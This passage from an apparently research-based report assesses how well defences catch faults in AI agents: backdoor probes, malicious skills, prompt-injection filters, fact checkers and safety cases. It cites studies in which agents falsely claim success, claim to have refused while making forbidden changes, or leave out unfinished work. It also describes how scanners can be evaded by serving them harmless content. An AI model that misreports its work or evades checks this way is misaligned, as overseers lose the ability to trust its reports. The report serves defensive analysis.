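Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing text. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained a small classifier on these values to separate inputs that set off a backdoor from other inputs. It scored above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. But the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, and others may be harder to detect. The method also works only when the trigger is present, so it can detect a backdoor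 being set off while the model is running but can't show beforehand that the model is safe. And a company that rents a hosted model usually has no access to its activations.

### Pinning, rescanning, curated registries and waiting periods

Pinning protects an agent only if the agent's software enforces it. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini let an attacker swap a trusted plug-in for a malicious one even when the trusted one was pinned to a hash. AIR says that marketplaces can't fix the flaw and that users have to update their agents.

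Pinning works best for components that load nothing from outside. The operator can regularly rescan other components and whatever they download. An attacker can defeat this by serving harmless content to the scanner and harmful content to the agent. The operator can prevent that by storing a reviewed copy of the outside content and blocking the original address.

A curated registry can review each component once on behalf of all its users, but standards vary. OX Security says that nine of 11 MCP marketplaces accepted its malicious test server and that GitHub's managed registry blocked it. When Koi examined ClawHub, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. ClawHub has since added scanning, but Wang and colleagues found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills across ClawHub and two other registries that advertise security checks.

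Stricter rules for publishers may reduce the number of malicious components that need detecting. Phoenix Security's *The Acceleration*, citing the security company ReversingLabs, reports that malware fell by 43% on PyPI and by 60% on NuGet, a registry for Microsoft's .NET platform, after both tightened their login and publishing rules. But malware on npm more than doubled in 2025. Attackers may have moved there, in which case the rules protected PyPI and NuGet without reducing total malware.

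A waiting period would have kept out the short-lived dforge-mcp release. It would have done much less against the skills that Liu and colleagues found, which went undetected for up to three months. It also would not stop a component that behaves well until the period ends.

### The numbers that are missing

Estimating how many malicious components scanners miss requires a random sample of the components that no scanner flagged. Suppose reviewers closely examined a random 3,000 of the 94,093 skills that Liu and colleagues never ran, and found nothing malicious. By the "rule of three", the 95% upper confidence limit on the malicious share would be about 3 divided by the sample size, or 0.1%. Even a review this large could therefore not rule out about 94 undetected malicious skills, more than half the number the study confirmed, and the reviewers could also have missed some in their sample.

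The benchmarks also need attackers who adapt to the scanner. Guo and colleagues revised their generated skills until the attacks worked, but they didn't keep revising them until they passed the scanners. A real attacker can do both. A fairer test would let a separate team submit a skill, learn whether the scanner flagged it and try again, up to a set number of times. This would measure how quickly detection falls and how many attempts an attacker needs to evade the scanner.

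To test how well rescanning catches skills that change after review, a registry could let researchers publish harmless skills that load text from a web page, then alter the page after approval. The new text would contain only an instruction to contact a server that counts the agents reaching it. Researchers could then compare how long the registry took to notice the change with how many agents had already contacted the server. This would show how much protection rescanning gives and how often a registry would have to do it.

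## How reliably can automatic checks find factual errors?

An accounts agent built from clean components can still misread an amount, or tell the finance director that it has paid an invoice when it hasn't. A three-way match catches the wrong amount, but much of what agents write has no matching record, and employees can't check thousands of statements a day. An automatic checker, usually another language model, can instead compare each claim with evidence.

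Supporters of automatic checking argue that a checker doesn't have to be perfect, because it only has to pick out the claims a person should read. Critics reply that a checker built from a language model makes many of the mistakes it should catch. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer, and warns that this affects the use of one model to judge another.

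### Wrong answers to factual questions

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tests how well models recall facts in fields such as law, health and software. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining to answer scores zero. In the October 2026 edition, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it got 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Its published scores imply that it got about 59% right and only about 5% wrong, because it left far more questions unanswered or partly answered.

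The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that weren't right, including refusals. Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 4% means that, of the responses that weren't right, 4% were wrong answers. It doesn't mean that 4% of all its answers were wrong. A model can get a low rate by declining almost every question. A very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate (1%) in the previous edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*.

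Models have improved quickly on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it, Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8, and GPT-6 Astra later reached 44 on the same edition. The questions are hard and test recall, so the error rates don't apply directly to an agent that can read the invoice.

Refusals can also reverse a ranking of models by error rate. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeated the earlier study of invented package names with five newer models. The models still invented between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they named. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest error rate per package but the lowest per response, because it refused 31.5% of the requests.

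### Citations in research reports

Research agents search the web and write long reports with citations. An error here usually means that the cited page doesn't support the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarizes two tests of 100 tasks each. On DRBench, between 78% (OpenAI Deep Research) and 94% (Claude with search) of citations supported their claims. That measure covers only cited claims, so leaving out a doubtful claim doesn't lower an agent's score. On DRACO, whose tasks come from real use of the search service Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. DRACO grades reports against rubrics, so its percentages aren't comparable with DRBench's.

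A claim can be true even if its citation is bad. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) separates claims that no source supports from claims whose citations are missing or cover only part of the evidence. A false claim can also have a respectable-looking citation. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined reports from 14 models and found that the links worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest point for every provider. Accuracy fell further as the agents searched more. A checker that only opens the link and compares topics would miss many of these errors.

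Having an agent review its own report can make the citations worse. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), 68% of the reports that the agent Sonar DR produced after reflecting on its draft contained no citations.

### False reports of success

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and describe how they had done it. The files fit within every model's reading limit. A program then checked the record of tool calls, counting a file as opened if the agent had received even one line unique to it. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. Agents could admit this without penalty, but 80.4% of these incomplete reviews misled the user, either by claiming full coverage or by not mentioning the gap. The table shows six of the models.

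| Model | Runs with unopened files | Share of those runs with a misleading report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 75% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 96% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

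Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, the benchmark on which Yu and colleagues tested their airline rules. In 36% of the failed conversations, or 6% of all conversations, the agent's closing message claimed success although the database showed that the task had failed. The share was 3% of failures in the telecoms tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani suggests that this check may deter false claims, but one set of tasks isn't enough to establish that.

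Agents falsely report success much more often on harder tasks. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered websites so that agents had to notice and recover from problems. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared the task complete in about 65% of runs, but 55% of those runs had failed for Opus and 58% for Sonnet. Four other agents declared completion almost every time, and between 54% and 85% of their runs had failed. A company that treats "done" as evidence needs to know the rate of false reports for its own tasks, because the rate ranges from a few percent to more than half depending on the task.

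### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training produces factual errors and that grading preserves them. Their theorem concerns a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible false ones. Now use the model to sort a mixture, half of it valid statements from the training text and half random falsehoods, by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|*E*|. If *m* is the share it sorts wrongly, then

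*share of false statements the model generates ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ*

The term *δ* measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their actual share of the training text. Kalai and colleagues show that standard training tends to make *δ* small. They assume that the training text contains no errors, which makes the result stronger, since real text contains many.

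For example, the bound is high for a birthday that appears nowhere in the training text. Each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny. Nothing in the text distinguishes the right date, so the model sorts right dates from wrong ones little better than chance, *m* approaches one half, and nearly every date it generates is wrong. For arbitrary facts like this, the error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

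Later training could teach the model to decline, and Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They blame grading for the errors that survive. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right then gains by guessing. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. A model with probability *p* of being right should then answer only if

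*p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0*, which means *p > t*

At a confidence threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that no model can reach 100% accuracy, because some questions have no available answer, but any model can decline to answer them.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues instead that the architecture is the cause. In its experiments, an outside program called the Oracle decided whether the model could answer, and no false answer got through. The paper concludes that incentives alone can't teach a model to abstain so precisely. But the experiments show only that an outside check works when it is reliable. Kalai and colleagues themselves describe an error-free system that answers from a fixed database and otherwise says it doesn't know.

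*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises a more limited objection, that the theory names both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but doesn't separate them by experiment. Other evidence is mixed. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites a study by Kirichenko and colleagues in which training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining, on average. *HalluHard* (2026) found that the effect of reasoning varies by model. It also found that models decline questions about made-up things more readily than questions about obscure real ones, so they may guess most when they know a little about the subject.

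Training models to abstain can also make them abstain too often. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) cites an "abstention trap" that one team encountered in such training. If a model declines every time, every attempt earns the same reward, so training can't teach it when an answer would have been correct.

### How many errors checkers catch

The simplest check is to ask the same model twice. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model answered each question twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. Models could also decline without the check. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

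| Model | Wrong answers, without and with the check | Right answers, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28%, 9% | 71%, 61% |
| GPT-5 | 44%, 14% | 49%, 42% |
| Grok 4 | 47%, 15% | 49%, 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30%, 20% | 37%, 34% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three models but only a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It can't catch a mistake that the model makes both times. It also removed some right answers from every model, which lowers the model's score on an ordinary benchmark and gives developers a reason not to use the check. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in the question, the check improved the score at every penalty they tried.

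Advani tested whether language models can find false reports of success. Five judge models read about 300 conversations under several sets of instructions. Advani had sorted the failed conversations by the wording of the closing message, and human labels for a sample of 200 agreed with the sorting 91.5% of the time. Advani scored the judges by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No judge exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification, because confident closing messages misled them. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the current leading models are newer and might do better.

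A simple program that counts words and word pairs scored 0.83 on tasks that weren't in its training data. When it flagged as many conversations as the best judge, it caught four to eight times as many false successes. It costs almost nothing to run, so Advani recommends using such programs to decide which conversations a person should read. But the program detects how agents in this benchmark write when they are wrong, and doesn't check whether a claimed refund exists. A new agent with a different style could make it useless until somebody retrains it.

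Advani reports that the judges scored worse, 0.54, on a second benchmark, AppWorld. This is weak evidence against the judges because every task in that test set had failed, and the two groups being compared differed only in whether the agent had admitted the failure. A judge that recognized every failure would have no reason to rate one group as more suspicious than the other, so it would also score about 0.5.

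Checkers can also miss errors when they have access to the evidence. The desktop checker that Yang and colleagues built could open the finished files and still passed most imperfect results. Long texts may be harder still. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that language-model judges favour longer answers even when these contain errors, and often pass fluent falsehoods as correct. A checker's results on short answers and customer-service chats are therefore a poor guide to how it would do on a 40-page legal or medical report, where one wrong date may sit among hundreds of correct statements.

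### One thousand claims

Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. A checker catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. It catches 40 false claims, misses 10, and wrongly flags 95 true ones, so only about 30% of its 135 flags are correct.

Whether this checker is useful depends on what the company does with the flags. If an employee reads all 135 flagged claims and corrects the false ones, the error rate falls from 5% to 1% with about an eighth of the work of reading everything. If the software deletes every flagged claim, the company loses 95 true claims along with 40 false ones. A larger share of the flags are right when more of the claims are false. If 300 of the 1,000 claims were false, the checker would flag 240 of them and 70 true ones, so 77% of its flags would be right.

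Adding a second checker with the same accuracy helps only if it makes different mistakes.

| Arrangement | False claims flagged, of 50 | True claims flagged, of 950 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Two that make identical mistakes | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Two independent checkers, flag if either objects | 48 | About 181 | 21% |
| Two independent checkers, flag only if both object | 32 | About 10 | 77% |

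### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Real pairs of models fall somewhere between identical and independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so that two good models don't look alike merely because both are usually right. By this measure, better models are more alike, which is a problem for a company that hopes to pair two leading models. Some of the similarity may be harmless, since a question can have one nearly correct wrong answer that well-informed models all choose.

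*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. If three forecasters have errors of equal variance *σ²* and correlation *ρ*, then

*variance of the error in their average = σ² × (1 + 2ρ)/3*

Averaging the three models reduces the variance by only 15% because their correlation is 0.77, compared with 53% if it were 0.2.

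Forecasting results probably overstate how often models make the same errors in fact checking. When an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters err in the same direction, even if they reason differently. A checker that opens the invoice also has evidence that wasn't in its training, whereas a forecaster has to judge an event that hasn't happened yet. The forecasting study is therefore better evidence against polling several models for their opinions than against giving one model a reliable document.

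### Inherited errors, added errors and omissions

An agent inherits an error when its source is wrong or out of date. The accounts agent might accurately quote last year's price list. In the browser study, an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return, received a forged message that the request had succeeded, and declared the task finished without checking the order's status. A checker that reads the same price list or message will confirm the error, whether the source is simply wrong or somebody has poisoned it.

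An agent can introduce an error even when its source is correct, for example by misreading an amount. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a case in which Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of its Gmail quota, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted all the eligible messages. The error messages in the agent's record contradict its report, so comparing the two exposes the false claim.

Omissions are harder to find because there is no false sentence to check. In another of these cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added the requested songs to a Spotify account but abandoned the removals after reading a notice. It marked the task complete and reported only the additions. Every statement about the additions could be true, so a checker needs the original request, the notice and the final report to find the omission.

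| Check | Inherited errors | Added errors | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the same model twice | Only if its answers differ | Only if its answers differ | Rarely, unless only one answer leaves the fact out |
| Comparing a claim with the page it cites | No | Yes, if the page covers the whole claim | No |
| Comparing a claim with an independent source | Yes, unless that source has the same error | Yes | Only if the checker has a list of what the text should cover |
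| Comparing the report with the agent's tool calls | No | Yes, for claims about what the agent did | Yes, if the request says what the agent had to do |
| Inspecting the final state of the system | Yes, for a false message of success | Yes, for claims about the result | Yes, if the checker knows the intended result |

Even the last two checks depend on someone defining the task correctly. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had put the work on the wrong branch, which the tests did not check, so the pull request the user wanted updated had not changed.

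### A test that could settle the dispute

Researchers could put outdated figures into some of the sources that current agents use, then have the agents write long reports in fields such as accounting, law and medicine. The researchers would then know which errors came from the altered sources. Two experts would independently label every claim and list the important facts each report left out, and the study would record how often they disagreed. The researchers would then give the reports to automatic checkers from several developers, with and without access to independent records.

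To measure a recall of about 80% to within five percentage points, a test needs roughly 250 false claims. If 5% of claims are false, experts would have to label about 5,000 claims to find that many. Researchers should report recall and false alarms separately for each field and each kind of error, since a checker could do well overall while failing to catch any omissions.

The most useful number would be how often two checkers miss the same error. If each misses 20% of errors and they do so independently, both will miss 4%. A result near 4% for checkers from different developers would support screening at scale, with people reading the flagged claims. If the result were near 20%, a second checker would add almost nothing, and companies should spend the money on independent records instead.

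## What can be claimed about the safety of the whole agent?

A filter may stop 98% of prompt injections in a test, but injections are only one way the accounts agent can cause harm. To estimate the harm from the whole agent, a company has to add up every kind of fault:

*expected harm = Σ (number of faults × share missed × average harm of a missed fault)*

The Σ means the company does the multiplication for each kind of fault and adds the results. The table uses invented numbers for 10,000 tasks and initially treats every missed fault as equally harmful.

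| Kind of fault | Faults in 10,000 tasks | Share missed | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 100 | 2%, by the filter | 2 |
| Compromised component | 10 | 100%, because no tool call reveals them | 10 |
| Factual error | 300 | 60%, by the result checks | 180 |
| Total | 410 | | 192 |

If the company cuts the filter's miss rate for injections from 2% to 0.2%, the total falls from 192 to 190.2. Lowering the miss rate of the result checks from 60% to 50% would prevent 30 faults. A fuller calculation would have a separate row for false data, such as an attacker's account number in the supplier directory.

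The priorities change once the faults have different costs. Suppose a missed injection costs 4,000 euros on average, a compromised component 50,000 and a factual error 100. The expected loss is then

*2 × 4,000 + 10 × 50,000 + 180 × 100 = 526,000 euros*

Compromised components now cause 95% of the loss, although they make up only 5% of the missed faults. The better filter saves 7,200 euros.

Attackers may also change their methods in response to the defences. Suppose the better filter leads ten of the 100 attackers to tamper with packages instead. Almost no injections get through, but the number of compromised components doubles to 20, and the total number of missed faults rises to about 200.

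A good filter result supports a claim about injections like those in the test. To say anything about the total, the company needs the other rows too. Benchmarks can help estimate the miss rates, but not how often faults occur, because researchers plant the faults. The company has to estimate that frequency from its own records.

### When a company can multiply miss rates

Suppose an injected payment has to get past two checks, and each misses 10% of attacks. Together they miss 1% only if the second check also misses 10% of the attacks that got past the first, but those attacks are often harder to detect. Say that 90% of attacks are crude and each check misses 1% of them, while 10% are skilful and each check misses 91% of those. Each check still misses 10% overall. Although the checks fail independently within each group, together they miss 0.01% of the crude attacks and 83% of the skilful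 ones, which is 8.3% of all attacks.

Without a joint test, the company can claim only that the two checks together miss no more attacks than the better one does alone, which is 10% here. To claim a lower miss rate, it has to run both checks on the same attacks and count how many get past both. Even the 10% limit assumes that one layer doesn't undo another. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports a small test, with one model, of a program added to deliver a sandboxed agent's approved requests. The program restored the agent's legitimate uploads but also delivered secrets.

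### What zero failures proves

None of the 288 banking attacks on NOMOS reached its goal. If every attack had the same probability *p* of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of *n* failed attacks in a row would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*

The rule of three follows from this, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 288 attacks the limit is about 1%, so the result is compatible with a filter that lets one attack in 100 succeed. The approximation is poor for very small tests. With five trials, 3/*n* gives 60%, but the exact formula gives 45%.

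Repeated tasks weaken the result further. The 288 runs came from only 16 user tasks, each run 18 times with different attacks or repeats. Runs of the same task share its wording and tools, so they may succeed or fail together. With *m* runs per task and a correlation *ρ* between them, the test is worth about as much as this many independent runs:

*n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)*

If *ρ* were 0.2, the 288 runs would be equivalent to about 65 independent runs, and the upper limit would be 4.6%. If all runs of a task ended the same way, the 288 runs would be equivalent to 16, and the limit would be 17%.

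A count of zero also applies only to the outcome that the researchers counted. Yu and colleagues counted attacks that reached the attacker's goal, so their count excludes the 8 runs, out of 288, in which an injected payment went to somebody else.

The calculation also assumes that future attacks resemble the tested ones, but an attacker can keep changing the attack until it works. If each new version has a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, and the attacker can then reuse the version that worked. In MemoryDojo, rewriting the planted text to suit the memory system Letta tripled the attacker's success rate. Against such attackers, it is more useful to know how many attempts a skilled team needed to succeed.

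### Why one clean run is weak evidence

An agent can behave differently on the same task even when nobody attacks it. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) measured how often a single test run misses damage that the agent causes in other runs. Nine models worked on 20 tasks in simulated customer-service and IT departments, for a total of 2,128 runs. Each run started from a fresh copy of the database. A program compared the database before and after the run and counted any irreversible change outside the scope of the task as damage. This includes changes that somebody could technically reverse but that bypassed a required approval.

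In the main task, a board has to approve a change before the agent may go ahead, so the agent should stop and wait. Models from all six families sometimes failed to do so. Llama 3.3 70B caused damage in 12 of 16 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 5 of 32.

No model caused damage in every run of any task, so a tester who tried each task once would often find nothing wrong. Across the 13 combinations of model and task that caused damage during development, a single run showed no damage 80% of the time on average. Khurdi had also used these models to adjust the tasks, which weakens that figure. For models held back to confirm the results, the figure was 57.5%, but it came from only five combinations, fewer than the minimum of eight that Khurdi had set in advance.

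Repeating a task makes the test more sensitive. If an agent causes damage with probability *p*, the chance that *k* runs all look clean is

*(1 − p)ᵏ*

At Opus 4.6's rate of 5 in 32, one run misses the problem 84% of the time. It takes 18 runs to bring the chance that they all miss it below 5%.

Khurdi concludes that tests before deployment can't certify an agent and that each change should be checked when the agent commits it. The data support the second point better than the first. Running all 20 tasks 18 times takes only 360 runs and would usually reveal a fault as frequent as Opus 4.6's. The harder problem is that a company can't list every task its agent will face. Khurdi also designed the tasks to make damage fairly frequent but not certain, so the damage rates don't apply to ordinary work.

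The study also shows that safety results depend heavily on what testers measure. In all 12 of its damaging runs on the main task, Llama 3.3 wrote that it had refused to make the change, so a judge reading only the transcript would have recorded safe refusals. On the three models held back for confirmation, the simulation's own checker passed 18 of the 20 damaging runs of this task because it examined only the fields named in the goal. Khurdi's severity scale gave its lowest rating to a run in which an agent wrongly reassigned 189 customer cases, because the scale is based on the type of change and not the number of records.

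### Perfect scores and what they leave out

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, describe a system that issues a certificate for an agent's run if the run's record passes five checks. These check that a valid contract authorised the run, a gateway approved each action that had an effect, refused actions had no effect, nobody altered the record, and the recorded inputs match those declared for the run. The system rejected every faulty record in tests of two attacks, bypassing the gateway and altering the record, with 10,000 trials of each. They write that these results confirm the mechanism but don't establish a security property.

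They also state that a certified run can be harmful, because the contract may authorise a harmful action. For example, the payment to the false account could get a certificate if the contract allows payments to any account in the directory.

Their security theorem limits the chance that an attacker obtains a certificate for a run that broke one of the system's guarantees:

*chance ≤ tiny cryptographic term + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃*

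The three *ε* terms are the chances that an action goes unrecorded, that the agent uses an undeclared input, and that the recorder's clock fails. They can be added even if these failures are not independent, because the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of their chances. If each is 1%, the chance of at least one failure is at most 3%. Each operator has to estimate these terms, which depend on how well the company manages its credentials and records. The theorem has seven assumptions, including that nobody has compromised the gateway or the recorder. The attack on LiteLLM broke an assumption of this kind.

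A perfect score can also reflect how the researcher built the test. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (Metere, 2026) compares OpenClaw with enclawed, Metere's modified version of it. In the main test of 1,600 messages, half of which were attacks, enclawed blocked every attack and no legitimate message, while OpenClaw blocked nothing. The attacks represent the four mismatches that Metere's comparison of log and effects is meant to detect, such as an action that hits the wrong target.

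For three of the four, however, Metere generated the attacks from text patterns that enclawed's filters search for. The "wrong target" attacks were messages that contained an email address and a phone number. Blocking them shows that the filter recognises such text, but not that the runtime would detect a payment that reached the wrong account. Metere acknowledges that this test measures coverage of the filter's own patterns, and adds a second test with attacks written by language models.

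Enclawed scored 100% there too, but the score counted a message as an attack only if the filter blocked it or a fixed set of patterns matched it. When Metere added patterns to the filter, the filter blocked about 15% more messages from four models, yet the score stayed at 100%. Some messages that models had written as attacks had passed the earlier filter without being counted as misses.

Metere limits the claim of obsolescence to the four mismatches. None of the three faults in the invoice example is among them, because the comparison misses leaks and ignores amounts, and the log correctly records the false account as the recipient of the payment.

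High failure rates also need careful interpretation. In *AGENTS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) planted harmful instructions in 328 versions of 76 office tasks. They tested 20 combinations of a language model and agent software, with no added defences. Of the 6,560 runs, 68.0% were unsafe. The agent still completed the user's task in 97% of the unsafe runs, so task completion is poor evidence that a run was safe.

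But every run contained a planted risk, so the 68.0% doesn't measure how often agents cause harm in ordinary work. In some cases, a forbidden attempt also counted as unsafe even if the system blocked it. In the harm sum, the figure could at most help estimate the share that an agent with no added controls misses.

Even then, a single figure would hide large differences between routes. Instructions hidden in a secondary part of a skill led to unsafe behaviour in 98.7% of runs, compared with 46.5% when they came through an MCP server. These percentages exclude inconclusive runs and safe runs with no sign that the agent had encountered the instructions. The attackers in the benchmark used one route at a time and couldn't adapt during a run. Zhou and colleagues also exclude poisoned training data and tampering with the agent's built-in tools. The results cover malicious skills, but they provide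 no figure for the row on a compromised package inside the agent's own software.

### A ledger of claims

Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, proposes a way to keep such limits attached to results. Each conclusion about an agent goes into a ledger with its evidence, a verdict and the boundary within which the verdict holds. There are four possible verdicts:

- Supported: the evidence backs the claim within the boundary.
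- Unsupported: the evidence conflicts with the claim, or a condition that the claim requires doesn't hold.
- Unresolved: the experiment can't distinguish between the possible explanations.
- Not evaluated: nobody ran the experiment.

Alzahrani tried the ledger on an investment agent in a simulated market. The agent contains no language model, so the findings about its parts don't apply to the accounts agent, but the reasoning does. One component estimates whether the market is rising, stagnant or in crisis, and a second uses the estimate to generate scenarios of future returns. A gate checks the scenarios, and an optimiser then chooses investments within fixed limits.

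Giving the second component the market's true state made no measurable difference to the agent's results, but the component kept only 29% of the difference in average returns between rising and crisis markets, so it could have hidden any benefit from better estimates. Alzahrani recorded the claim that better estimates wouldn't help as unresolved. A company could similarly misread a filter test. If a new filter doesn't reduce successful attacks, the reason may be that the agent's model ignored every attack in the test.

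Alzahrani also switched off the gate. The investments stayed within their limits, and the agent's largest fall in value, 9.9%, was the smallest in that set of tests. No one could have told from these results that the gate was off. So a company whose accounts agent has lost no money for a month can't conclude that its filter was working, or even running.

Another row of the ledger covers an attack on the trusted program that enforces the investment limits. Alzahrani described this attack but didn't carry it out, so the verdict is "not evaluated". A summary score would not have shown that the attack was untested.

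### A safety case for the accounts agent

Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and railways combine claims like these into a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case has four parts: a claim about what the system will or won't do under stated conditions, an argument that this claim follows from smaller claims, evidence for each smaller claim, and the assumptions that the argument needs but doesn't prove.

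Suppose the accounts agent makes 500 payments a month, averaging 2,000 euros each. It pays only for goods from existing suppliers, always below 10,000 euros, and a separate gateway holds the bank credential. The company wants to claim that wrong payments will cost less than 2,000 euros a month on average.

The argument starts from the gateway, which is the only way money can leave. A payment can go wrong in its payee or its amount, and a payment the company doesn't owe counts as a wrong amount. If the company controls both, and a compromised package can't bypass the controls, losses should stay small. The table sets out the parts of the argument with invented evidence, using Alzahrani's verdicts. It also includes two claims that people might wrongly read into the case.

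| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments go to the supplier's own account | The gateway refused 300 test payments to other accounts, and an employee phones the supplier about every change | The phone number comes from the contract, and every directory change leaves a record | Supported |
| Payments don't exceed what the company owes | Auditors found no error in 1,500 supervised payments that had passed a three-way match | The agent can't write orders or delivery records | Supported, for goods with a delivery record |
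| A compromised package can't bypass the gateway | Harmless test packages failed to reach the bank by any other route | Nobody has compromised the gateway | Supported, for the routes tested |
| A compromised package can't leak invoices | A test package sent decoy invoices to another account with the same model provider | None would rescue the claim | Unsupported |
| The agent's reports to the finance director are accurate | None | None stated | Not evaluated |

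The company's target is to lose no more than one average payment a month, or one in 500. To show this with 95% confidence under the 3/*n* rule, the company needs about 1,500 independent supervised payments without a loss, which takes three months. Ordinary invoices include few attacks, so the company also needs the tests with false accounts and malicious packages.

These results would support the company's claim about payments, but not a claim that invoices stay confidential or that the agent's reports are reliable. The company also couldn't call the agent "safe", because that would be a claim about all five rows. The finance director would have to check the reports against other records, and the company would have to fix the leak, accept it or keep sensitive invoices away from the agent.

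The evidence applies only to the system the company tested. A new model, package or gateway version can change the results, so the safety case should state which changes require new tests. It should also state which events require stopping the agent. A single payment to an attacker would be enough, even if the monthly loss stayed below the target.

A safety case can also be persuasive but wrong. The people who write it usually want the company to approve the system, so they may look harder for supporting evidence than for a route around the gateway. A separate team should try to break each assumption and publish its failed attempts as well as its successes.

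### Whether to deploy agents at all

AI Now, a research institute, argues that agents are unfit for safety-critical and national-security uses. Its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf tested whether agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI could safely check untrusted code for security flaws, a job that companies advertise them for. Despite the agents' existing safeguards, instructions hidden in the material made them run an attacker's commands on the user's machine.

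AI Now attributes the failure to the design of language models, which can't reliably separate instructions from data, and concludes that better models of the same kind won't fix it. It advises against any agent that reads untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. It also advises against agents whose output feeds safety-critical decisions or an automated process that doesn't clean its inputs. The accounts agent reads strangers' invoices and can reach a payment service, so AI Now would probably advise against it.

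AI Now does not accept human approval as a solution either. Like Metere, it warns that people who get too many requests may approve them without thinking, and it adds that people tend to trust automated systems too much.

Supporters of limited use can accept all of this about the model and still disagree about the whole system. Rhodes and Kang, for example, assume that an attacker may control the agent's planner, and they try to limit what the planner can do. The AI Now demonstration shows that agents that can run commands on the user's machine can be attacked, but it doesn't test an agent that can only send payment requests to a separate gateway with its own records. AI Now grants that limiting an agent's autonomy may reduce its exposure, but expects deployers to struggle to remove the problem completely.

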